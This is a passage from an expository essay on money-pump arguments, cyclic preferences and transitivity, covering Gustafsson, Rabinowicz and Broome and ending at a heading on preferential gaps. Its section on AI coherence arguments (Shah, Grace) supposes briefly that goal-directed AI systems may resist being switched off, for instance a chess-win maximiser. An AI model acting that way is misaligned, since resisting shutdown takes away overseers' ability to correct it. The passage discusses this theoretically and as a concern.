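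Such choices need not be mistakes. Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer argued in *Violations of Transitivity under Fitness Maximization* (2007) that an animal whose choices depend on its energy reserves can violate transitivity while maximising its fitness, its expected success in surviving and reproducing. McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston described another way this can happen in *Natural Selection Can Favour 'Irrational' Behaviour* (2014). The food an animal sees now can indicate what it will find soon, so an animal that maximises its long-run rate of feeding should use that information when it chooses.

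For example, suppose that item A provides 10 units of energy and takes 5 minutes to eat, B provides 6 and takes 2 minutes, and C provides 3 and takes 1 minute. The net value of an item is its energy minus what the animal could have gained by foraging during the time it spent eating. If A and B occur together only in poor places, where foraging yields 1 unit per minute, A has a net value of 5 and B of 4, so the animal should choose A over B. If C occurs only in rich places, where foraging yields 2 units per minute, the net values there are 2 for B, 1 for C and 0 for A, so the animal should choose B over C and C over A.

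The best policy is therefore to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In either kind of place, the animal's preferences among the three items are transitive. The cycle appears because the pair on offer changes what the animal should expect, and therefore how much it gives up by taking a long meal.

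## How does a money pump exploit cyclic preferences, and does foresight prevent it?

An agent may have good reasons for every preference in a cycle and still lose money because of the cycle. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, gave the first example, which they credited to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. A department head offers Mr S. a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). Mr S. prefers A to B and B to C because each time the higher rank outweighs $500. But he prefers C to A because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank.

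Mr S. prefers the associate professorship to the assistant professorship, so he pays the department head $25 to exchange the assistant post for the associate one. He then pays another $25 to exchange that for the full professorship. But he also prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, so the department head offers him a third paid exchange. If he accepts, he will be back in the post he started with, having lost everything he paid.

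### The classic pump

Suppose an agent with preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A holds A, and an exploiter charges one unit of money for each trade. The money pump can work from any starting point in the cycle.

| Trade | Agent then holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | 0 |
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

Each trade gives the agent something it prefers to what it had. After three trades, it has A again but is three units poorer, and the exploiter can start another round.

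A money pump works only if the agent is willing to pay for whatever it strictly prefers. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, treats this as a requirement of rationality: if X ≻ Y, then there is some slightly worse version of X, X⁻, such that X ≻ X⁻ ≻ Y. An agent with no such margin could keep its money by refusing every fee. The requirement might fail for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, such as the smallest coin. Gustafsson suggests charging such an agent the coin with some probability instead of for certain, so that the exploiter has a chance of gaining and no risk of losing.

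The fees must also be small enough not to change the agent's preferences, so that it still prefers A to B when it is two units poorer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) point out in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* that only the last trade needs a fee. An agent that swaps A for C and C for B for free, then pays to get A back, has paid for something it could have kept for free.

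The money pump argument requires the agent's preferences to stay the same throughout. Davidson and colleagues say they would reconsider their verdict on Mr S. if he had changed his mind about A and C after his first two choices. The economist Paul Anand and the philosophers Sven Ove Hansson and Robert Nozick have objected that an agent should be free to revise its preferences as it goes. Gustafsson agrees that revising them is not irrational, but thinks this doesn't help to defend the cycle. If an agent has to give up its cyclic preferences to keep its money, the argument against those preferences has succeeded.

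The classic pump also assumes that the agent treats each trade as if it were the last. This is the easiest assumption to reject.

### Looking ahead

Losing money to someone who knows more does not show that an agent is irrational. The money pump argument must therefore assume that the agent knows from the start which trades the exploiter will offer. An agent with this knowledge can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices, starting with the last, and using those predictions to decide what to do now.

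An agent with foresight can reason backward through the three trades in the table. If it reached the last trade, holding B, it would pay for A. Accepting B in the second trade therefore means finishing with A and paying three units in all, whereas refusing means keeping C and having paid one. The agent prefers C to A even at equal cost, so it would refuse. The first trade is then a choice between keeping A for nothing and finishing with C for one unit. The agent accepts the first trade and refuses the second. Nobody has exploited it, because it has paid one unit for an option it prefers to the one it started with.

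To avoid the pump, the agent has to predict its own choices, because making a plan isn't enough. Gustafsson considers an agent that looks over all the available plans and picks one with an acceptable result, without asking whether it will carry the plan out. Suppose it regards A, B and C as acceptable, but not A⁻, because A is the same thing without the fee. It may then plan to make the first two trades and keep B. But once it holds B, its only remaining options are B and A⁻. It prefers A⁻, so it abandons the plan and pays the fee.

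### Pumps that work against foresight

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, described a pump that works against agents who use backward induction, which for some time had seemed to answer the argument. The exploiter makes three offers in total, from the same series as before: C for A, then B for C, then A for B with a fee. If the agent accepts an offer, the exploiter moves on to the next trade, and if the agent refuses, he repeats the offer.

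We can work backward through this pump, assuming a fee only on the trade from B to A. The agent will accept the last offer, whatever it is, because every trade in the series gives it something it prefers. If it accepted the first offer, it now holds C. Trading C for B will lead it to finish with A⁻. If it refuses, the exploiter will repeat the offer and the agent will finish with B. Since A⁻ ≻ B, it trades. If it refused the first offer, it still holds A. Trading A for C will lead it to finish with B, and refusing again will lead it to finish with C. Since B ≻ C, it again trades.

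The first offer is therefore a choice between finishing with A⁻ and finishing with B, and the agent accepts. It makes all three trades and ends up paying for A, even though it foresaw every step.

This reasoning assumes that the agent would choose rationally, and would expect to go on doing so, even after making an irrational choice. The game theorist Ken Binmore and others have objected to this assumption in backward induction generally. Gustafsson shows how the pump can fail without it. Suppose the agent believes that accepting the first offer would be a mistake, and that after one mistake it would make others, refusing the two remaining offers and finishing with C. If it refuses the first offer, it will finish with B, which it prefers to C. Accepting is therefore a mistake, as it believed, and it expects further mistakes only after that one. Its beliefs are consistent, so it can refuse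 the first offer and pay nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with a simpler pump in which the agent pays at the start. The agent holds A. The exploiter makes up to three offers and stops once the agent accepts one.

| Node | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It keeps A but pays a small fee (A⁻) | It goes on to node 2 | A⁻ |
| 2 | It gets B | It goes on to node 3 | B |
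| 3 | It gets C | It keeps A for free | C |

At node 3, the agent would take C because C ≻ A. Refusing at node 2 would therefore lead to C, and the agent would take B because B ≻ C. Refusing at node 1 would then lead to B, and the agent takes A⁻ because A⁻ ≻ B. In effect, it pays the fee at once to avoid later offers that it knows it would accept, although it could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

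At every node, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake. Suppose the agent could reach node 3 without making an irrational choice. It would still be rational there and would take C. But it could predict this at node 2, so refusing B there would be irrational, because B ≻ C. The agent therefore can't reach node 3 without an irrational choice. Now suppose it could reach node 2 without one. It would still be rational there and would take B. But it could predict this at node 1, so refusing A⁻ there would be irrational, because A⁻ ≻ B. The only rational choice is therefore to pay at node 1.

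The same method works for cycles of any length, such as the cycle of 1,001 settings in Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer. Suppose the man's device is off, and an exploiter can move him directly to any setting and pay him the money that goes with it. The exploiter first offers to leave him alone for a dollar. If he refuses, the next offer is setting 1,000 with $10 million, then setting 999 with $9.99 million, and so on down to setting 1 with $10,000. He would accept the last offer, because he prefers setting 1 to setting 0. He would accept setting 2 at the offer before it, because refusing would lead to setting 1 and he prefers setting 2. The same reasoning applies to each earlier offer, so he would accept setting 1,000 at the second offer. Since he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000 even after paying a dollar, he pays the dollar at the first offer.

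Some critics object that a money pump need only cost the agent a trivial amount. Frederic Schick answers that paying anything for something the agent could have kept for free is enough to make the point. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also show how to make the loss as large as one likes. Suppose the agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A even when the preferred option costs one cent more, whatever the prices. The last offer is C for one cent, the one before it B for two cents, the one before that A for three cents, and so on. With about a hundred million offers, the first is to keep A for $1,000,000.02, which the agent accepts by the same reasoning as before.

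Tom Dougherty proposed a pump that does not use backward induction. As Gustafsson and Rabinowicz describe it, the agent starts with one unit each of A, B and C. It can trade a unit of A for a unit of C, then a unit of C for a unit of B, and finally a unit of B and a small fee for a unit of A. If it makes all three trades, it again has one unit of each but has lost the fee. The agent prefers to accept each trade regardless of what it does about the others, so it does not need to predict its own behaviour. But the pump works only if the goods come in units, the agent's preferences do not depend on how many units it already has, and accepting or refusing one trade does not affect what it does about the next.

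### Choosing node by node

The pump that takes payment at the start avoids the main objection to backward induction, but it still relies on a principle Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability. Under this principle, whether an option at a node is rational depends only on the parts of the tree the agent can still reach from there. The options it had earlier and its original plan make no difference.

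The pump depends on Gustafsson's principle at node 3. An agent that reaches this node has refused B, which it prefers to C, and the only point of refusing B was to keep A for free. If it were willing to follow through and keep A, the pump would fail. The agent would be choosing between B and A at node 2 and between A⁻ and A at node 1, so it would go on at both nodes, finish with A and pay nothing. But Gustafsson's principle requires it to compare only A and C at node 3, and it prefers C.

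Gustafsson assumes that nothing an agent remembers gives it a reason to choose one way or the other. He defends this by comparing options the agent has already turned down to sunk costs. Once an option is gone, its loss is the same whatever the agent does next, so it should not affect the choice. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, objects that Gustafsson seems to treat agents as if they could not remember their earlier choices, but his assumption is slightly different because it allows the agent to remember everything that happened.

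If an agent with complete and transitive preferences heads for the best outcome on the tree, that outcome remains the best within reach at every node along the way, so choosing node by node, as the principle requires, never leads the agent away from it. With cyclic preferences, an outcome that was acceptable at the start can lose to the only alternative left at the end, as A loses to C at node 3. Defenders of resolute choice, the policy of carrying out an earlier plan even against a present preference, therefore reject the principle. If they are right, the pump shows only that an agent with cyclic preferences should not choose node by node.

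### From acyclicity to transitivity

Even if the money pump works, it rules out only cycles of strict preference, but a utility function requires full transitivity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has stated the argument as a short theorem, which makes this gap clear.

Consider an agent that quotes a price for moving between any two possible worlds. Let p(v, w) be the amount it would pay to move from v to w, or a negative number if someone would have to pay it to move. A money pump is a route that returns to its starting point and along which the prices add up to more than zero. Shah's theorem says that if there is no money pump, then

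p(u, v) > 0 and p(v, w) > 0 together imply p(w, u) < 0.

The proof is that if p(w, u) were zero or more, the route from u to v to w and back to u would have a positive total and so would be a money pump.

Shah acknowledged that the set-up makes some substantial assumptions. The agent quotes a price for every move, its prices don't change over time, and it must be impossible to pump even if nobody is trying to. The theorem also adds up the quoted prices regardless of whether an agent that looked ahead would make the moves. In that respect it formalizes the classic pump and does not cover pumps that work even on agents with foresight.

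The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that an argument of this kind establishes acyclicity, but not the transitivity of weak preference that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs. Suppose an agent would pay 1 to move from C to B and 1 to move from B to A, but would demand 3 to make any other move. Someone who led it from C to B to A and back to C would collect 2 and pay 3, and would lose money on every other round trip too, so nobody can pump this agent. Judged by what it will pay for, the agent prefers A to B and B to C, but it will not pay to move directly between A and C in either direction. Its preferences are acyclic but not transitive, because it has a preferential gap between A and C.

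Gustafsson gets from acyclicity to transitivity by first arguing for completeness. If there are no preferential gaps, an agent that does not weakly prefer A to C must strictly prefer C to A, so every violation of transitivity has the form

A ≽ B ≽ C ≻ A.

If both weak preferences are strict, the loop is a cycle of strict preferences and the money pump applies directly. Otherwise the loop contains at least one indifference, as with the coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups.

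Davidson and colleagues thought that a series of even swaps was enough to show that such a drinker is irrational. They reasoned that someone who is indifferent between neighbouring cups will swap the first for the second, the second for the third, and so on to the last, despite preferring the first. But an agent that is indifferent between two cups may also refuse to swap them, and one that sees where the swaps lead has a reason to refuse.

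Gustafsson therefore turns the indifferences into strict preferences by adding small fees. Suppose the drinker prefers the first cup A to the last cup B, but is indifferent between a middle cup C and each of them. For a small enough fee, A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. Since C was exactly as good as A, and A⁻ is worse than A, the drinker should prefer C to A⁻. A small enough fee on C then gives C ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻. Since B was exactly as good as C, the drinker should also prefer B to C⁻. The result is

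B ≻ C⁻ ≻ A⁻ ≻ B,

which is a cycle of strict preferences that the pump can exploit.

This argument assumes that any fee, however small, breaks an indifference. Gustafsson admits that this is a special case of transitivity, which the argument is supposed to prove. A common counterexample is a person who is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remains indifferent when the Boston trip costs a dollar. Gustafsson replies that such indifference behaves like a preferential gap, and that a version of his pump against gaps will exploit it.

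He also gives an argument that does not rely on this assumption. Suppose that exactly one of three events will happen, each with some positive probability, and consider three gambles on them:

| Gamble | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | A | B | C |
| G₂ | B | C | A |
| G₃ | C | A | B |

If A ≽ B ≽ C ≻ A, then G₁ gives the agent something at least as good as G₂ does in events 1 and 2, and something strictly better in event 3, so it seems that the agent should prefer G₁ to G₂. By the same reasoning, it should prefer G₂ to G₃ and G₃ to G₁. One strict preference in the original cycle is thus enough to produce a cycle of strict preferences among the gambles, and the exploiter can offer the gambles instead of A, B and C. This assumes that an agent should prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some. Gustafsson thinks this assumption does not beg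 the question, because the standard counterexamples to transitivity are not counterexamples to it.

Both arguments depend on completeness. If the agent has a preferential gap between A and C instead of strictly preferring C, then G₁ isn't better than G₂ in event 3, and the cycle does not appear. Gustafsson has a separate money-pump argument against preferential gaps, but an agent may be able to avoid that pump by following a policy that never goes against its preferences. Thornley concludes that if completeness is in doubt, so is the money-pump argument for transitivity.

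Without completeness, Gustafsson can still rule out any loop of weak preferences that contains a strict one. On a finite set of options, the absence of such loops is exactly Dean's condition for the one-way kind of utility function, which does not determine the agent's preferences. So even if we accept all of Gustafsson's other premises, his arguments against loops do not by themselves show that the agent has a full utility function.

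### Does a sure loss show a defect?

An agent that pays for something it could have kept for free has done badly, but that doesn't show that its preferences are at fault. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz deliberately leave open whether they are. In his book, Gustafsson argues that they are, using two principles. First, it is irrational to knowingly pay an exploiter for what one could have kept for free. Second, rationality cannot depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation. On this view, cyclic preferences are irrational even if the agent never meets an exploiter, and even if they also have good effects.

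Rabinowicz had earlier questioned whether being exploitable must prove that an agent is irrational. He compared his pump to a series of bets that a bookmaker can use to guarantee a loss for someone who violates Reflection, the principle that, roughly, your current beliefs should agree with those you expect to hold later. Yet there can be good reasons to violate Reflection. For example, someone who expects to be drunk at midnight and sure that she can drive should not be sure now that she will be able to drive then, even though this leaves her open to exploitation.

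An agent with ordinary preferences, such as only wanting more money, can also be certain to do worse than it could have. Gustafsson describes an infinite series of offers, each of which leaves the agent with a little more money than the last. The agent can stop at any point and keep what it has, but if it accepts every offer, it must give all the money back and pay a fee. Stopping at any point is worse than stopping one offer later, and never stopping is worst, so every plan is worse than some other plan.

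Doing worse than one could have does not prove that one's preferences are irrational. If it did, this example would show that it is irrational to prefer more money to less. Gustafsson therefore distinguishes forgoing a benefit from being exploited. An agent that looks ahead need not accept every offer in the infinite series, because it would refuse the first if it expected to accept them all. It will miss out on some money, but it does not have to pay for what it already had.

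For the same reason, he and Rabinowicz do not rely on a money pump by John Cantwell. In that pump, the agent first chooses which of A, B and C to pursue, and then always pays for an option it could have had for free. But this need not be the option it started with, so the agent may end up with something it prefers to its original holding, and the exploiter may have had to give up something valuable to collect the fee.

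In the pump that takes payment at the start, the agent pays to keep its original holding, A. One could still defend its choice at node 1. The agent cannot make its later self refuse C, so it can't really keep A for free, and A⁻ is better than the B it would otherwise get. Gustafsson agrees that this choice seems rational given the agent's preferences. He argues against the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent can't rely on itself to keep A.

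The philosopher Brian Hedden compares such cases to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each of the two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both defect than if they both cooperate. We don't conclude from this that either player has irrational preferences. Perhaps an agent at different times is like a group of people who each choose sensibly but do badly together. Gustafsson replies that the players want different outcomes, whereas the agent in the money pump has the same preferences at every node.

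The reply shows that the loss doesn't come from a conflict between the agent's earlier and later selves. They share the same preferences, but those preferences form a cycle rather than a ranking. At every node, the agent prefers A to A⁻ and C to A, yet it considers no outcome best. The money-pump argument was supposed to settle whether this is a defect.

Johanna Thoma has suggested that some money-pump arguments combine two standards that do not belong together. They have the agent reason by backward induction, which makes sense if its aim at each moment is to get the best of what is still available. They then judge its whole series of choices by what was available at the beginning, which makes sense if its aim was fixed at that point. Gustafsson sees no reason to reject either standard, since the two never conflict for an expected-utility maximiser. If an agent's preferences prevent it from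 meeting both, he takes that as evidence against the preferences. Someone who accepts only one standard will draw a different conclusion.

Cyclic preferences may also face an objection that does not involve exploitation. In an earlier article, Gustafsson suggested that Davidson and colleagues told the story of Mr S. to illustrate a problem he would face in a single choice. In *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, Piper disputes this reading and argues that the money pump, and cyclical choice in general, essentially involve choices made over time. The 1955 paper does raise the problem of a single choice just before it introduces the bribes. It defines a rational choice as one where the agent prefers no other alternative to the one selected. If the department head had offered Mr S. all three contracts and let him take one for free, he could not have chosen rationally by that definition,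 because he would have preferred another contract to whichever he took.

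## Can every preference cycle be described away?

A money pump works only if the agent finishes with something it could have had for free, and whether it does depends on how we describe the outcomes. The philosopher Adam Bales imagines an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to trade it for a banana, pays another to trade the banana for a carrot, and pays a third to trade the carrot for an apple. It seems to prefer bananas to apples, carrots to bananas, and apples to carrots. But the agent may care when it has each item. It might prefer a banana to an apple at time 1, a carrot to a banana at time 2, and an apple to a carrot at time 3. These preferences involve six different outcomes and do not form a cycle.

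A utility function for this agent is easy to write down. It assigns a value of 1 each to having a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, and subtracts 0.01 for every penny spent. Making all three trades is then worth 3 − 0.03 = 2.97, while keeping the apple throughout is worth only 1, so on this description the agent spent its three pence well.

Sometimes a finer description is plainly the right one. In an example from the economist Amartya Sen, a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever the guest leaves. The guest takes a large apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the large one. These choices form a cycle if outcomes are described only by which fruit the guest takes. But the guest takes the small apple only because it would be rude to take the larger of two apples. Taking the large apple and leaving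 an orange is not rude, so it is a different outcome from taking the large apple and leaving the small one.

The problem is that the same method removes every cycle. We can replace each option with "this option, when that one was the alternative". Three options then become six outcomes, and each outcome appears in only one pairwise choice, so the agent's choices can't form a cycle. A utility function that assigns 1 to the outcome the agent picks from each pair and 0 to the other will always fit.

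Transitivity still applies to these finer outcomes, but it constrains only preferences that nobody can observe. John Broome's example is Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, visit Rome than go mountaineering, and go mountaineering than stay at home. Maurice might say that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, but not when it is Rome. If we treat these as two outcomes, his preferences are

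home (not Rome) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (not mountaineering).

By transitivity, he must also prefer the first outcome to the last. But nobody can offer him that choice, because each outcome is defined by a different alternative. In *Rational preference* (1996), James Dreier calls such preferences impractical and notes that no behaviour could reveal them. If we may always describe outcomes this finely, transitivity rules out no observable behaviour.

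We can also save transitivity without redescribing the outcomes, by supposing that the agent changed its mind between choices. This explanation also fits any behaviour, unless we limit how the agent's preferences may change. Regenwetter and his co-authors could test for cycles only because they assumed that each person's rankings came from a stable mixture.

### What a utility function predicts

Redescription also weakens the argument that very capable AI systems will maximise expected utility because they would otherwise be exploitable. Bales points out that even if this conclusion is true, we can infer nothing from it about what the systems will do unless we know something about their utility functions.

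Rohin Shah made this argument in 2018, using a construction that others had given before. Suppose we know an agent's entire policy, meaning what it would do after every possible history of observations and actions. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent gets a utility of 1 at every step by following its policy, and no other policy does better, so it maximises total utility whatever that policy is. The construction needs a small change if the agent can be shut down, because the agent might gain by departing from its policy once to stay running and collect more utility later. Assigning 0 to every step after a departure prevents this.

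Shah's examples include a robot that does nothing but twitch and an agent that always takes the action whose name begins with the letter A. Both maximise some utility function, and there is no particular way to exploit either, but neither seems to have a goal. The usual reasons for fearing powerful AI systems concern goals. A system with a goal may acquire resources or resist being switched off in order to achieve it, and a slightly mistaken goal may lead to disaster. But a small mistake in a utility function need not be disastrous. If a function assigns 1 to good histories and 0 to bad ones, but wrongly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, the worst that can result from the mistake is a stubbed toe.

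Shah also considers an AI system that could predict everything with certainty. It would not need probabilities, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would require little more than transitive preferences over outcomes. He thinks it would be very strange if we could infer from transitivity alone that the system was dangerous.

Shah expects people to build advanced AI systems that have goals, but this is a prediction about people, not a consequence of the axioms. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound. He observes that every object in the universe perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the actual consequences of its behaviour and 0 to any others. But he thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace also defends such a connection in AI Impacts'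 *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), after restating Shah's argument.

To predict anything from the claim that a system maximises utility, we must restrict the utility functions it might have. Bales suggests that we could study the systems that current training methods produce, if future systems are likely to descend from them, or argue that capable systems will tend to have simple utility functions. We would also have to restrict the system's beliefs, since sufficiently strange beliefs can explain almost any action. With such restrictions, we could predict, for example, that a system whose utility is the number of chess games it ever wins, with no limit on when or where, has a reason to avoid being switched off.

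Requiring a policy to be simple rules out one that would need a table larger than the universe to store, but it still allows a motor connected to a random number generator, which has no goal. Training may provide a stronger restriction. One commenter on Shah's post argues that reinforcement learning usually rewards a system for the results of its actions. A system that wastes effort going round in circles would earn little reward, so training would remove any tendency to make circular trades. This is a good reason to expect that tendency to be rare in systems trained this way, but it comes from what the training rewards rather than from the axioms.

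### Which differences may count?

Broome wants transitivity to rule out some preferences, so he limits how finely we may describe outcomes. He proposes counting two outcomes as distinct exactly when some difference between them could rationally justify preferring one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Either way, we can explain away a cycle only by pointing to a difference that an agent may rationally care about. If Bales's trader eats a piece of fruit at each time and likes variety, the times reflect such a difference. If it cares only about the time on the clock, Broome can treat an apple at time 1 and an apple at time 3 as the same outcome, and the cycle returns.

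The regret cycle is a harder test. In that cycle, X ≻ Y ≻ Z ≻ X because the agent especially dislikes large regrets. Suppose that missing out on 1 unit doesn't bother it, but missing out on 2 costs it 1 unit of utility. In three equally likely states, X pays 1, 2 and 3, Y pays 2, 3 and 1, and Z pays 3, 1 and 2. If the agent takes X rather than Y, it never misses out on more than 1, so X has an expected utility of 2. If it takes Y rather than X, it misses out on 2 in the third state, so Y has an expected utility of (2 + 3 + 0)/3 = 5/3. The other two pairs work the same way:

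| Choice | Expected utility of the first | Expected utility of the second |
|---|---|---|
| X or Y | 2 | 5/3 |
| Y or Z | 2 | 5/3 |
| Z or X | 2 | 5/3 |

X is worth 2 when the alternative is Y but 5/3 when the alternative is Z. If we may treat X in these two choices as two different prospects, there is no cycle, and the agent is maximising expected utility.

Whether we can describe a cycle away by counting the missed payoff as part of the outcome depends on whether it is rational to prefer getting 1 when one could have had 2 to getting 1 when one could have had 3. This seems rational if the agent feels regret and regret is unpleasant, because it is rational to want to avoid unpleasant feelings. But if the agent feels nothing and simply counts the missed payoff against its choice, someone who thinks that only what the agent receives should matter will say that the two outcomes are the same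 and the cycle is real. On that view, two agents could make the same choices and only one would violate transitivity. With an artificial agent, we would need to know why it avoids the larger shortfall, and we might not be able to learn that from its choices alone.

Broome's proposal therefore requires judgements about what it is reasonable to care about, which many decision theorists want to avoid. David Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome distinguishes two versions of this view. An extreme Humean thinks that no preferences are irrational. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but thinks that some patterns of preference are, such as cycles.

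Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. If a moderate Humean allows every distinction between outcomes, she can't call any pattern of observable choices irrational. If she disallows some distinctions, she is saying it is irrational to have a preference between certain outcomes, which no Humean can accept. For example, she can't call the agent with no feelings of regret irrational without saying that a missed payoff is the wrong sort of thing to care about.

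Dreier tries to use the agent's own concerns to decide whether cyclic preferences are rational. He would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering to staying at home because of how those two options are related. If Maurice hasn't noticed the cycle, or has noticed it and doesn't care, his preferences are irrational. If he wants to avoid being a coward, they may be rational. To check, Dreier would ask him to imagine choosing between mountaineering and staying at home when Rome was the alternative to each. Maurice should then prefer to stay at home, since that would not be cowardly.

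*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) objects that this check can fail for someone whose reasons are just as good. Mauricette has the same three preferences as Maurice, but she prefers home to Rome because visiting Italy when she could have stayed at home would make her homesick. Otherwise she loves Rome, and she loves skiing more than staying at home. She may therefore prefer mountaineering even to staying at home when Rome was the alternative. In her case, we need to divide Rome, not home, into two outcomes.

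The article also defends moderate Humeanism by arguing that decision theory assumes from the start that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the agent. The axioms apply once we have that description, but they can't be used to check whether it is correct. A moderate Humean can then condemn cycles without judging what people ought to care about. However, an observer must find out what an agent cares about before accusing it of having a cycle. Some philosophers would instead keep the coarser descriptions and accept that rationality does not always require transitivity.

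We can sometimes test a proposed description by holding it fixed and looking at further choices. If Bales's trader wants a banana at time 1 and a carrot at time 2, it should refuse to trade a banana for an apple at time 1. If it instead accepts whatever trade comes next in the cycle, regardless of the time, we would have to revise its utility function after each offer. A function revised in this way can describe every past trade without predicting the next one.

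### Transitivity and having preferences at all

Donald Davidson, who helped publish the story of Mr S., later argued that transitivity is part of what it means to have preferences, just as it is part of what it means to have a length. To measure length, we assign numbers to objects so that longer objects get higher numbers. Suppose we found that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. We would suspect that we had made a mistake, that the rods had changed between comparisons, or that we were comparing something other than length, rather than conclude that the rods had cyclic lengths.

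Davidson thought something similar holds when we interpret a person. We can't observe preferences directly, so we attribute beliefs and preferences together in a way that makes sense of what the person does. This requires us to find the person largely consistent. If someone's choices formed cycles wherever we looked, we would have no grounds for saying that they preferred one thing to another. On this view, such cycles are evidence that there are no preferences to attribute, rather than that the person's preferences are irrational.

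This gives us a reason to look for a finer description when we find a cycle, but it does not guarantee that a good one exists. Nor does it rule out local cycles in an agent we can otherwise understand. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would choose in a circle on about a quarter of all trios. The median respondent to Osborne and Rubinstein's holiday questionnaire violated transitivity on only about 7 per cent, and we can easily say that such a person had preferences about holidays.

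An agent can be intelligible even when its preferences form a cycle that includes every option. The self-torturer's cycle includes all 1,001 settings, but we know what he would do at each one and why. One of Tversky's students could state the rule behind his choices between gambles, and we can use that rule to predict his choices even when they form a cycle.

A defender of Davidson could answer that we understand these people only because they have other preferences that are transitive. The student prefers more money to less and better odds to worse, and the self-torturer prefers more money and less pain. This is a good point about interpretation, but anyone who makes it concedes that an agent can combine transitive preferences about money and odds into cyclic preferences about gambles. Davidson's argument therefore supports a requirement of overall consistency, but it does not show that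 genuine preferences never form cycles, which they must not do if a utility function is to represent them.

Davidson's argument also matters less to someone exploiting a machine than to someone interpreting its behavior. If the machine hands over a penny each time someone offers it the next fruit in a cycle, the exploiter gets the money whether or not the machine has preferences. The argument would change how we describe the loss, because a machine without preferences can't do badly by its own standards.

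### Preferences over states or whole histories

A dispute on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, raises the problem of description in a more practical form. In *a confusion about preference orderings*, a blogger writing as nostalgebraist asks what is supposed to be wrong with going round a cycle. If A, B and C are states of the world that include everything the agent cares about, then an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A has lost nothing, even if it does so 10,000 times.

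If the agent cares about money, the states must include how much it has. An agent that starts in A with $10 and pays $1 for each of three moves ends in A with $7, which is a different and worse state. It could complete the cycle only by then getting $3 for nothing. The harm therefore depends on a fact about the world, which is that the agent can't get money for nothing. An agent that knows this can take it into account when it plans.

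Nostalgebraist adds that sensible planning often means moving to a less preferred state. Suppose an agent is in A and prefers C to A and A to B, but can reach C only through B. It should move to B, but an agent that only ever moved to states it preferred would stay in A. Nostalgebraist concludes that money pumps exploit this short-sightedness, not the cycle itself. The objection is fair against the classic pump, but not against the pump that takes payment at the start, where the agent pays because it looks ahead. In a footnote, nostalgebraist suggests that the real objection to cyclic preferences may be that they leave a planner without a clear aim.

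Several commenters replied that decision theorists should take preferences to be about whole histories of the world rather than its state at a single moment. On this view, an agent may pay to go around a cycle because it prefers a history in which it does so. Grace's essay for AI Impacts describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she may simply have wanted to go to Paris for a while.

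If preferences are about histories, a money pump also needs the assumption that the agent's earlier trades don't affect how it compares its remaining options. Without this assumption, even the pump that takes payment at the start can fail, because an agent that prefers C to A in general might prefer A to C after turning down B to keep A.

One commenter shows that the assumption can hold even when an agent's preferences depend on time. Someone who likes to wear a red shirt on weekdays and a green one at weekends might pay a dollar to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. Nobody has exploited her, because each payment gets her the shirt she wants. But suppose that for next Monday she prefers red to green, yellow to red, and green to yellow. She starts with a ticket for a red shirt that day, trades it for a yellow ticket, trades that for a green one, and then pays a dollar to get the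 red one back. If she cares only about what she wears and how much money she has, she would have been better off not trading.

Nostalgebraist objects that nobody chooses between complete histories of the universe. If preferences over histories can take any form, the theory has almost no content, and it is hard to see why anyone took money pumps seriously. The commenter answers that we can group histories into large sets, such as all those in which she wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000. She is indifferent to most other details, including what the universe was like five billion years ago. This grouping makes money pumps possible again, but only on the assumption that she does not care about the trades themselves.

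Another commenter suggests a narrower restriction, to agents that care about the state of the world at a particular future time. He thinks people will probably build AI systems like this, because people care about the future and the systems would be very powerful. Such an agent could not defend a circular series of trades by saying it enjoyed them. It would regard a return flight from Paris as a waste of money unless the trip had changed something that still mattered at that future time.

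## Can an agent without a utility function avoid exploitation by keeping to a policy?

The pump that takes payment at the start works because the agent, at its last choice, ignores the options it has already turned down. An agent could instead follow a policy that takes those options into account. If its preferences have gaps, the policy only has to settle choices that the preferences leave open. If its preferences form a cycle, the agent must at some point follow the policy by choosing an option it likes less, and philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent could do that.

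### A pump for preferential gaps

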